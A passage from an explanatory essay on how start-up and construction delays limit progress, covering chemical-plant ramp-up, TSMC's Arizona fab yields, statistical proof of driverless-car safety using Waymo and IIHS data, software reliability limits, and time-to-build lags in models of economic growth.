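Many plants still performed badly afterwards. In the first three months they produced about 40% of their design capacity. In months 7 to 12 they averaged 72%, and 22 of the 43 plants with production records were still below 85%, the usual minimum target. Merrow and colleagues thought a plant still doing badly after a year would need major new investment to recover.

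New technology explained much of the variation. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94% of design capacity in months 7 to 12, and the others averaged 66%. Merrow and colleagues fitted this equation for output as a percentage of capacity:

output = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S.

N is the number of process steps not used commercially before. B is the percentage of the plant's heat and material calculations based on data from earlier plants rather than theory. W rates the difficulty of handling waste from 0 to 5, and S is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 otherwise. A plant that handles liquids, with one new step, a B of 80 and a W of 1, should reach about 98% of capacity. A plant that handles solids, with three new steps, a B of 40 and a W of 2, should reach 44%.

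The equation accounts for about 90% of the variation in output, but this probably overstates its accuracy, because Merrow and colleagues chose the four factors from a much longer list and judged the equation on the same 43 plants they had used to fit it. The simple comparison between plants with and without new steps is more dependable. The team also found that the total number of steps made no difference once they had allowed for the new ones, which suggests that a complicated plant can start well if its steps are already proven.

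Vogtle Unit 3 did much better than the average plant in the RAND study, producing about 95% of its maximum output in its first year. AP1000 reactors were already running in China, so the design was no longer new. Unit 3 had also reached full power before its first year of commercial operation began, whereas the RAND figures include plants that were still working up to full output.

### TSMC's first factory in Arizona

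TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, announced in 2020 that it would build factories in the United States. Its first Arizona factory makes chips with a process called N4, which TSMC was already using in Taiwan.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | First equipment arrives |
| April 2024 | Trial production of wafers begins |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | High-volume production begins |

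The longest interval, about 16 months, was between the first equipment and the first trial wafers. TSMC could not find enough skilled people to install the machines and faced disputes over safety and management, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024). Because of these problems, the company postponed full production from 2024 to 2025. It then beat the revised date, according to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*.

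The factory's yield, the share of chips that work, was high from the start. Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan* reported a yield slightly higher than that of TSMC's factories in Taiwan, while the company's annual report described the two as comparable. The factory was contributing to profits by July 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

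### Why a wafer takes three months

A wafer is a disc of silicon, usually 30 centimetres across, that holds many chips. The factory builds the chips in layers. For each layer, machines typically deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, print a pattern with light, etch away the unwanted parts, and clean and measure the result. An advanced chip needs hundreds of these steps, and they have to happen in order because each layer sits on the one below. If a chip has 70 patterned layers and each takes 1.3 days, the wafer spends 91 days in the factory.

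Much of that time is queueing. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is

u/(1 − u) × processing time,

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. If machines are busy two-thirds of the time, wafers wait twice as long as they spend being processed, so only about 30 of the 91 days are processing. At 90% busy, they wait nine times as long. Managers accept long queues because the machines are too expensive to leave idle. They can move a few urgent wafers to the front of every queue, which delays the others, but even a wafer that never waited would need about 30 days in this example.

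A chip factory starts and finishes wafers every day, but an engineer who changes an early step waits about three months to see the effect on finished chips. That allows only four full learning cycles a year. TSMC's Arizona factory went from trial wafers to high-volume production in six to eight months, or two to three cycles. That is very few for perfecting hundreds of steps, so most of the knowledge behind its high yield must have come from Taiwan.

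### How defects limit yield

A speck of dust or a flaw in a film can ruin a chip. If such defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip with an area of A square centimetres has AD defects on average. The chance that it has none is

Y = exp(−AD),

and this is the yield. The table compares a small chip with one of about the largest size that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure.

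| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

A wafer holds about 600 of the small chips. Cutting defects from 0.5 to 0.1 per square centimetre raises the number that work from about 360 to 540. The same cut raises the share of large chips that work from almost none to nearly half. Real yields of large chips are often better than the formula implies, because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits. Yields can also be worse, for example if a badly adjusted machine damages every chip in the same place.

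Suppose each learning cycle takes three months and engineers remove 30% of the remaining defects in each one. Getting from 0.5 to 0.1 then takes five cycles, or 15 months. Shortening the cycle to six weeks cuts this to seven and a half months. If they keep the three-month cycle but find better changes that remove half of the remaining defects each time, they need three cycles, or nine months.

### Learning more from each cycle

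Engineers can shorten a cycle with a partial run, which takes a wafer through only the steps they want to study. In the earlier example, a run of five layers takes about a week instead of three months. Partial runs are good for finding defects within those layers but can miss problems that depend on the rest of the process, such as heat from a later step damaging an early layer. Engineers can also find defects early by inspecting ordinary wafers partway through the full process.

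Split batches make each cycle more informative without shortening it. Wafers usually travel in batches of up to 25, and engineers can treat some of them differently at a chosen step before returning them to the same route. Suppose they want to test two temperatures, two gas pressures and two etching times. There are eight combinations, so a batch of 24 provides three wafers for each. Every comparison still uses the whole batch, since 12 wafers get the higher temperature and 12 the lower, with the same split for pressure and time. Testing the three changes one after another would take nine months and could miss a temperature that works well only at one pressure.

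Simulation can save some wafers too. A model of etching might predict how deep a hole will be after 60 seconds, but it is less useful for defects whose cause nobody has identified.

The biggest saving comes from copying a factory that already works, including its equipment and settings. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) models the main drawback, that the new factory has to put off improvements. Changing the process might improve it, but staff then have to relearn how to run it. In this model, delaying changes is best when staff start with little knowledge, learning is difficult, demand is rising steeply and the product will soon be obsolete, all of which are true of many new chips.

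TSMC's plans for its second Arizona factory imply a much faster start. Equipment was due to arrive in the last quarter of 2026, according to Chen, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives a target of the second half of 2027 for volume production. The gap between the two is 6 to 15 months, compared with about two years for the first factory. The target could slip again, since TSMC originally planned to open the second factory in 2026. And the first factory to use a new process has no other factory to copy, so it has to go through the slow learning cycles itself.

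### Production or experiments

Experiments take up machines that could be making chips for sale. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001), in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, used a mathematical model to weigh the output a factory gives up now against the value of higher yields later. New products often sell for the most during ramp-up, which makes lost output expensive. But learning is also worth more early on, because it improves everything the factory makes afterwards.

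Suppose a factory can make 100,000 chips a quarter and 61% of them work. It spends a tenth of its capacity on experiments for one quarter and so gives up 6,100 good chips. If the experiments then raise the yield to 70%, the factory gains 9,000 good chips in every later quarter. At a constant price, the experiments pay for themselves within one quarter. If the price halves after the first quarter, they take about a quarter and a half to pay off. Experiments run in the product's last quarter would lose money.

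A factory can also try to make up for a low yield by running faster, but Terwiesch and Bohn point out that higher speed causes more defects. In the example, running 10% faster increases the number of good chips only if the yield stays above 55.5%. They also considered managers who wrongly believe that yield improves automatically with output and so see little reason to run experiments.

Companies may undervalue experiments if they think of yield only as a way to reduce costs. In *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes*, Bohn and Terwiesch used examples from hard-disk manufacturing to show that yield is especially valuable when capacity is short, as it is during ramp-up. A factory that cannot meet demand can sell every additional good chip, so each chip gained through higher yield brings in its full selling price.

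### What AI and digital models could shorten

In chip factories, AI could help most by choosing better experiments. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research had engineers and algorithms compete to tune a simulated etching process. The engineers were better at getting close to the target, but the algorithms made the final adjustments much more cheaply. Having an expert begin and an algorithm finish halved the cost compared with the expert alone. The study covered a single simulated step, so it does not show how much time this approach would save across a whole factory.

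Faster computing can also remove delays between cycles. Changing a printed pattern requires a new mask, the plate that carries the pattern. Calculating the mask's exact shape takes a lot of computing, and Nvidia said in 2023 that its software could cut this calculation from two weeks to one night. Engineers would get a new mask sooner, but the next wafer would still take months to pass through the factory.

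An accurate digital model of a reactor could reveal some faults before fuel loading, when they are easier to fix. If engineers had predicted and prevented every fault in Unit 3, they might have cut five or six months from the start-up, leaving about four months of tests. The RAND study suggests that such predictions are hard for a new design, because plants performed worse when engineers had to calculate flows of heat and material from theory. Today's models are much better than those of 1981, but they still need data from similar plants.

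Regulators could shorten the remaining four months by dropping tests that only confirm the design. Unit 4 went through the same power levels as Unit 3, and by the tenth identical reactor some of those tests may reveal little. Tests that check whether workers have built and assembled a particular plant correctly are harder to drop. Unit 3 had started up successfully, but engineers still had to test Unit 4 to find its faulty pump motor.

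## Proving that driverless cars are safe

Developers of driverless cars can put thousands of identical cars on the road at once and add up their miles, whereas engineers at Vogtle had to start up each reactor in sequence. Developers need many miles because the worst failures are rare. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,600 years to cover the average distance per death.

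### How many miles a test needs

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to match the human record with statistical confidence. If deaths occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers should have only a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, so

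n = −ln(0.05)/λ = 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles.

If a fleet covers that distance without a death, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it, and ten thousand would take about 46 days.

A fleet with half the human death rate would still have a 78% chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 275 million miles. A test that allows one death would require 435 million miles, and one that allows two would require 578 million. The table gives the mileage that Kalra and Paddock calculated for other goals, all at 95% confidence.

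| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row requires so many miles because a 20% improvement is hard to tell from luck. Larger improvements are easier to demonstrate. If a fleet cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that it was safer than human drivers.

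### Why miles add up across cars

Adding cars shortens the test because a car's chance of crashing on any mile hardly depends on how far it has already driven. The cars run the same software, and software does not wear out. Ten thousand cars driving 27,500 miles each provide about as much evidence as one car driving 275 million miles. Adding patients or steel pipes does not shorten a study of ageing in the same way, because each year's damage builds on the last.

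Even a huge fleet can't eliminate all the waiting. A 46-day summer test includes no ice, just as wheat plots sown in the same autumn all share one season. The test also provides little evidence about sensors that deteriorate after several years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles to prove their cars safe before selling them, and suggested pilot studies as an intermediate step. In such studies, the public shares the risk of the test. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, 275 million miles would involve about three deaths, the same number as with human drivers.

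### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has now driven about that far. Waymo reports that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. About 100 million of those miles came in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the total would have reached about 350 million by the end of November.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its own crash data come from the reports it must send to the US road-safety regulator, and the human data come from police records. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about a third of them are not reported to the police. The counts below are calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes.

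| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

Because the first row includes only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. These are Waymo's own calculations, but other researchers can repeat them using public crash reports and the mileage Waymo releases. The company's most recent peer-reviewed comparison, from 2025, used the same methods on the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that this comparison showed 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

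The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 977 incidents involving several companies' driverless or supervised cars between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were trivial, such as a car touching a parking-gate arm, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles on comparable roads, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

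The reduction varied between cities, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes. The researchers made subjective judgements, although they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Insurance records also show a reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

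### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but that is weak evidence. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (This is higher than 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

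Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes. Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. Zero or one fatal crash would show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is below this human benchmark, but two or three would not. Even zero would need careful interpretation, because slower crashes kill fewer people, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

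Bishop (2016) replied to Kalra and Paddock in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* by proposing to count crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from being fatal. By Bishop's reading of the RAND figures, 100 cars could then pass the test by driving 10,000 miles each in a year.

This makes crashes a surrogate endpoint, which is reliable only if the share that are fatal stays about the same. Driverless cars change the mix of crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, while other drivers ran into them only 40% less often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that many of 78 more serious Waymo crashes involved serious mistakes by other drivers. So far the change seems favourable, since serious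 injuries have fallen by more than injuries overall, partly because about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which left fewer people to hurt.

### New software and harder roads

Waymo's comparison pools the miles driven under all versions of its software. The company says that separating them by version would leave too few miles for each to give reliable statistics, and that recent miles make up most of the total. But an average over many versions can hide a fault in the latest one.

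Suppose an update runs for a month before the next one replaces it. At a little over 4 million miles a week, the fleet drives about 17 million miles in that time and would normally have about 11 injury crashes. If the update doubled the risk, there would be about 22, which is usually enough to detect the increase. But a crash with a serious injury happens only about once every five months, so a doubling of those could go unnoticed for years. If miles driven by earlier versions didn't count as evidence, each version would need its own 275 million miles without a death, which would take Waymo about 16 months.

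That standard is too strict, because engineers test each update before release and it leaves most of the car unchanged. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to Kalra and Paddock's calculation for a similar reason. It describes research on how much driving adds to engineers' existing confidence in a car, including after the car or its use changes. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and think there is a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be nearly 99% sure of the lower rate. If they had started at 50%, they would reach only 89%. The method needs fewer miles, but the result depends heavily on the starting estimate, which is hard to check.

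Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. If ordinary drivers moved from San Francisco to Phoenix, their crash rate would fall by 71% without any improvement in their driving. Waymo adjusts for location but not for the time of day, although late-night driving is more dangerous.

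No adjustment can show how safe the cars are in conditions they have never driven in. The published comparisons exclude freeways and cover cities that get almost no snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey calls them safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The safety record has held up as the service has grown, though. When Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June, the overall reduction in injury crashes remained 82%.

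### Simulated driving

Developers simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to test on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and calculated what would have happened if its software had been driving one of the cars. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

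This is good evidence that the software would prevent many crashes that people cause, since it does not drink or speed. But a collection of human crashes cannot show how often the software would cause a crash that a human driver would have avoided.

Engineers can check a simulator by replaying trips that real cars have made and seeing whether the simulated traffic behaves as the real traffic did. They can also use it to predict a new software version's crash rate, then compare that with the rate on the road. Waymo similarly uses its public crash record to check its process for approving software releases. These comparisons work for minor collisions, which are common enough to count, but fatal crashes are too rare. If a simulator leaves out a situation that causes one death per 100 million miles, a billion simulated miles will include none of the ten deaths that situation would cause over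 the same distance on the road.

In 2023, a vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The driverless car then dragged the pedestrian. A simulator could expose a fault like this only if someone had thought to model a person trapped under the car, and a developer could easily leave out that scenario.

Tests before release can also miss faults that engineers already know about. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, reports that some problems continued after Waymo changed its software to fix them. Whatever tests the company ran on those changes, simulated or not, did not reveal that the problems remained.

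### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers on American roads have one death per 3.7 million hours or so, which makes the aircraft standard roughly 2,700 times stricter.

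The expected time to see the first failure is 10 billion hours divided by the number of copies under test. One copy would take more than a million years and 10,000 copies would take 114. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined three ways around this:

- **Extrapolating from repairs.** Engineers can record how much the failure rate falls each time they fix a bug, and project the trend forward. In one experimental program, the trend implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs show up so rarely.
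- **Testing faster than real time.** This helps with a system that receives one input a day, but a flight-control computer handles ten or more a second and has little time to spare between them.
- **Writing several versions.** Three teams can each write the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

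Cheap computing has weakened the second objection. A million copies running at 100 times real speed would complete 10 billion hours in about four days. But they would measure the failure rate only for the inputs that the simulator supplies, so the result would be no more accurate than the simulator's model of real flights.

Other specialists have largely accepted the main conclusion. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an international safety standard recommends statistical testing but recognises that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

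In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend mathematical proof instead, and designs simple enough to make proof practical. A proof covers every input, so it doesn't require long periods of testing. It can show that a program meets its specification, for instance that it always brakes when the distance to an obstacle falls below a set limit. But the proof assumes the car has measured the distance correctly. Nobody has an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera in the rain, so developers still have to test the car's perception on the road.

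## Construction lags in models of growth and business cycles

Time-to-build, or the gestation lag, is the delay between paying for new capital (buildings, machines and other lasting things used in production) and being able to use it. Since the 1930s, economists have used this lag to explain why economies swing between boom and slump. It also affects how fast an economy could grow if machines did nearly all the work, because a factory that takes two years to build can't help build another until it is finished.

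### Orders that arrive too late

Suppose shipowners want 100 ships but have only 80. Ten ships wear out each year, and until now the owners have ordered ten replacements a year. They start adding half of any shortfall to each year's order and subtracting half of any surplus. They ignore ships already on order. The table shows how the delivery time affects the size of the fleet.

| Year | Delivery in 1 year | Delivery in 2 years | Delivery in 3 years |
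|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| 4 | 99 | 105 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 103 | 115 |
| 8 | 100 | 99 | 110 |
| 10 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 89 |

With one-year delivery, the fleet approaches 100 smoothly. With three-year delivery, the owners order extra ships for four years because they see no improvement for most of that time. Those ships keep arriving after the shortage has ended, so the owners cut their orders, and a new shortage follows.

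*Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of the mathematics, credits the Polish economist Michał Kalecki with the first study linking time-to-build to swings in a whole economy. In *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles* (1935), Kalecki assumed that firms order more equipment when profits are high and less when they already have a lot of it. If I(t) is the rate of orders, θ the delay before delivery and U the rate at which equipment wears out, then

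I′(t) = (m/θ)[I(t) − I(t − θ)] − n[I(t − θ) − U].

I′(t) is the rate at which orders are rising. The first bracket is positive when new orders exceed the old ones now reaching completion. Equipment makers then get busier, which raises profits and leads to more orders. The second bracket is positive when deliveries exceed wear, so firms accumulate equipment and have less reason to order. The constants m and n measure how strong the two effects are.

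Kalecki put the average delay at 0.6 years and, with m = 0.95 and n = 0.121, obtained a cycle of about ten years, so a short lag can produce a long cycle. But he chose the constants so that the cycle would neither grow nor die out. If m were 0.90, each cycle would be about 40% as large as the one before, and the economy would settle down unless something disturbed it again.

Kalecki's firms, like the shipowners, react to present conditions without working out the effect of equipment already on order. In *Time-to-Build Echoes* (2006), Collard, Licandro and Puch studied an economy in which people plan ahead. The lag still causes cycles, but people smooth their spending over time, which dampens the cycles until the economy settles.

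How strongly people react to a shortage matters too. Ferrara (2013) gives a lagged version of Solow's growth model, in which people save a fixed share of output and each extra machine adds less than the last. Close to its resting point, the model reduces to

x′(t) = −r x(t − T),

where x is the gap between actual and normal capital, T is the lag and r is the speed at which the gap would start to close. Capital overshoots only if rT exceeds about 0.37, and the cycle becomes permanent only if rT reaches about 1.57. If a tenth of capital wears out each year and a third of income goes to its owners, r is about 0.067. Overshooting then requires a lag of more than five years, and a permanent cycle requires about 24. The shipowners overshot with a two-year lag because they tried to close half of the gap every year.

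In *Unifying time-to-build theory*, Bambi and Gori (2012) reached a similar result for an economy in which people plan ahead. With typical parameter values for the United States, a one-year lag produces fluctuations that fade. By their formula, permanent cycles would require a lag of eight or nine years, so construction lags alone are unlikely to cause recurring recessions.

### Kydland and Prescott

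In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Kydland and Prescott (1982) modeled the business cycle as the result of random changes in productivity. The construction lag affects how the economy responds to those changes.

Every project takes four quarters, and a quarter of its cost falls in each. If s_j is the total cost of projects that are j quarters from completion, firms' spending on construction in any quarter is

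0.25 (s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4).

Firms can choose only s_4, the projects they start now. Earlier decisions determine the other three, because firms can't enlarge, shrink or abandon a project once it is under way.

Suppose firms spread the spending on each project evenly over four quarters. If they normally start $100 billion of projects a quarter, they also spend $100 billion a quarter. If good news leads them to start $140 billion in one quarter, spending rises to $110 billion and stays there for a year. Without the lag, spending would jump to $140 billion and fall back a quarter later. In a slump, firms that start no new projects still spend $75 billion in the first quarter, $50 billion in the second and $25 billion in the third.

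Kydland and Prescott compared the model with postwar quarterly American data and called the fit "surprisingly good" for such a simple model. They considered two assumptions crucial: the construction lag, and preferences that make people unusually willing to work more in some periods and less in others.

Later tests gave the lag less support. *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (Altug, 1985) estimated a very similar model directly from the data. The model left much of the variation in investment unexplained, for both buildings and equipment, and it could explain much of the variation in working hours without the special preferences. Altug also rejected the assumption of equal quarterly payments. *Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects and Endogenous Growth* (Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues, 2016) reports that about 70% of the cost seemed to fall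 in the first two quarters. Other researchers have found the reverse, with little spending during a planning stage and most of it later.

Rouwenhorst (1991) argued that the lag contributed little to the model's success, because swings in output lasted mainly as long as the productivity changes that caused them. Many similar later models dropped the four-quarter lag and still matched the main features of the data. The lag may matter more for particular industries than for the whole economy. *Time-To-Build and Convex Adjustment Costs* (2001) tested whether investment in 16 American industries followed the pattern that time-to-build implies, and could not reject that pattern in five. Time-to-build also explained about a third of the differences between industries in how long changes in building investment lasted.

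### How long construction takes

*The Facts About Time-To-Build* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) used newspaper and trade-journal articles to measure the lag for new plants built by American companies. The average was about two years in most industries, twice the lag in Kydland and Prescott's model, although their figure covers machines as well as buildings. Large projects generally took no longer than small ones, and the lag was the same in booms and recessions. Only 9% of the firms delayed or abandoned their projects.

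Construction lags vary much more in India. In *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, Fernandes and Rigato (2025) studied public and private projects there, including steel plants, irrigation canals and airport terminals. Half of them took more than 2.5 years, the average was 3.5 years, and one in twenty took more than 15. A project ten times as large took about 50% longer. The samples may partly explain the difference from Koeva Brooks's results, since private companies building plants have more reason to finish on time than governments digging canals. In some places, actual lags also differ greatly from planned ones. Bambi and colleagues cite a study of housing in Kuwait in which builders expected construction to take 9.4 months and it took 18.2.

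Fernandes and Rigato also found that firms can partly choose how long their projects take. From 2015, audits by India's central bank forced some commercial banks to set aside more money against bad loans, and firms that relied on those banks found it harder to borrow. A firm one standard deviation more exposed to those banks than average started 7.5% fewer new projects, but had a 6% higher chance of completing an ongoing one in any given period. Ongoing projects were the quickest source of cash, and firms sped up the ones closest to completion most.

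Building faster usually costs more. During the Second World War, the US government sped up construction of the Pentagon by keeping workers on site around the clock, and the cost rose from a planned $35 million to $63 million. In the model that Fernandes and Rigato fitted to the Indian data, letting firms choose their building speed made investment 30% more volatile than with fixed lags. Their results and Koeva Brooks's cover only construction, and a finished plant may still need months of start-up work like that at Vogtle before it reaches full output.

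### Why uncertainty can bring a project forward

Uncertainty normally gives a firm a reason to delay building a plant, because the firm can't recover the cost if the plant turns out to be unprofitable. *Investment Lags* (Bar-Ilan and Strange, 1996) showed that a construction lag can weaken or reverse this effect.

Suppose a plant takes two years to build. It costs $30 million at the start and $60 million on completion, when it will earn all its revenue from a single contract. If the firm knows that the contract will bring in $80 million, it will not build, because it would lose $10 million. Now suppose the contract will bring in either $130 million or $30 million, with equal chances. The average is still $80 million, but the firm can start the plant and abandon it before the second payment if the news is bad. Half the time it gains $40 million, and half the time it loses the first $30 million.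 The average gain is $5 million, so the uncertainty makes the plant worth starting.

The firm has to start now, because a plant begun after the news arrives would open too late. If it could build the plant instantly, it would wait for the news and spend the $90 million only if the contract turned out to be worth $130 million. The lag therefore makes waiting expensive, while starting is less risky because the firm can quit.

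The result disappears without that freedom. If the firm had to commit the full $90 million at the start, it would expect to lose $10 million whether or not the revenue was certain. Majd and Pindyck (1987), cited by Fernandes and Rigato, showed in a different model that lags can also strengthen the case for waiting. The effect of a lag on cautious investors therefore depends on how easily they can stop a project and how quickly the opportunity passes.

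### How a lag limits fast growth

A two-year lag matters little in an economy that grows by 3% a year, but it matters a great deal if robots and automated factories could build copies of themselves within weeks.

Suppose that each year an economy produces output worth A times its capital K and invests a share s of that output. Without a lag or wear, capital grows at the rate sA. If sA is 0.1, a year's investment adds about a tenth to the capital stock, and if it is 10, the existing capital can pay for a complete copy of itself in about five weeks. When new capital arrives after a lag T, today's deliveries depend on what the economy could afford to order at time t − T:

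K′(t) = sA K(t − T).

To find the steady growth rate g, let K(t) = e^(gt). Capital was then smaller by a factor of e^(−gT) when firms placed the orders that are arriving now, so

g = sA e^(−gT).

Multiplying both sides by T e^(gT) gives gT e^(gT) = sAT. The Lambert function, W, solves equations of this form. W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by e raised to that same number, so W(20) is about 2.2 because 2.2 × e^2.2 is about 20. Therefore

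g = W(sAT)/T.

A two-year lag cuts growth from 100% to 43% a year when sA is 1, and from 1,000% to 110% when sA is 10. These rates compound continuously, so 100% growth multiplies capital by 2.7 in a year rather than by 2. When sA is 10, the lag lengthens the time capital takes to double from 25 days to seven and a half months.

The lag has a larger effect when growth is fast because the orders now arriving were placed when the economy was much smaller. At 110% growth a year, capital two years ago was only 11% of what it is today. W rises even more slowly than the natural logarithm, so making factories more productive adds less and less to growth. When sA is 10, cutting the lag from two years to one raises growth from 110% to 175%. Reaching 175% with the two-year lag would require an sA of about 57.

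The formula assumes that firms pay for a whole project at the start. If they spread the cost evenly over the construction period, as in Kydland and Prescott's model, money spends less time in unfinished projects. Matching the growth of spending to the growth of deliveries then gives

g = ln(1 + sAT)/T.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a third kind of delay, in which actual investment moves gradually towards the amount people want to invest. Part of any increase therefore takes effect almost immediately, and part takes much longer than the average delay. If η is one divided by the average delay, the growth rate g solves g² + ηg = ηsA. The table compares the three versions for a delay of two years.

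| Growth with no lag | Pay at the start, fixed lag | Pay evenly, fixed lag | Gradual response, same average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 43% | 55% | 50% |
| 1,000% | 110% | 152% | 200% |
| 10,000% | 196% | 265% | 683% |

At ordinary rates of growth, the three versions hardly differ. At very high rates, growth is far faster in the gradual version, because the small part of investment that arrives early soon funds more. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that delays would reduce AI-driven growth to roughly 60% of its rate without them. Their equation gives about 62% if the average delay is one year and growth without it would be 100%. With a fixed lag and much higher productivity, the loss would be far greater.

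### A check against Bambi's model

Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build*, analysed an economy in which output is likewise proportional to capital, but people choose how much to save. Bambi proved that this economy has a single steady growth path and approaches it through oscillations. In the survey's version of the model, the highest possible growth rate solves z = A e^(−zT), the equation above with all output invested (s = 1).

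Actual growth is lower than the maximum rate because people also want to consume. Bambi and colleagues use an A of 0.077 after wear, and preferences that make growth half the difference between the maximum rate and 1.7%. With no lag, growth is (7.7 − 1.7)/2 = 3%. A two-year lag lowers the maximum rate to W(0.154)/2 = 6.73% and growth to 2.515%, the figure Bambi and colleagues report. With a five-year lag, the formula gives 2.04%, which also matches their calculation.

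The loss of about half a percentage point a year compounds, so after 100 years the economy without the lag would be about 60% richer. When Bambi and colleagues let firms keep adding to projects until completion, with most of the spending near the end, growth with two-year projects recovered to 2.83%.

### Why a lag everywhere rules out infinite output

None of these growth rates, however high, leads to infinite output in a finite time, but some models of automation do. Erdil and Besiroglu describe economies with increasing returns, in which doubling every input more than doubles output. Returns can increase this way when more output funds more research and the new ideas make all capital more productive. If people can build more of every input, including workers in the form of AI, growth keeps accelerating.

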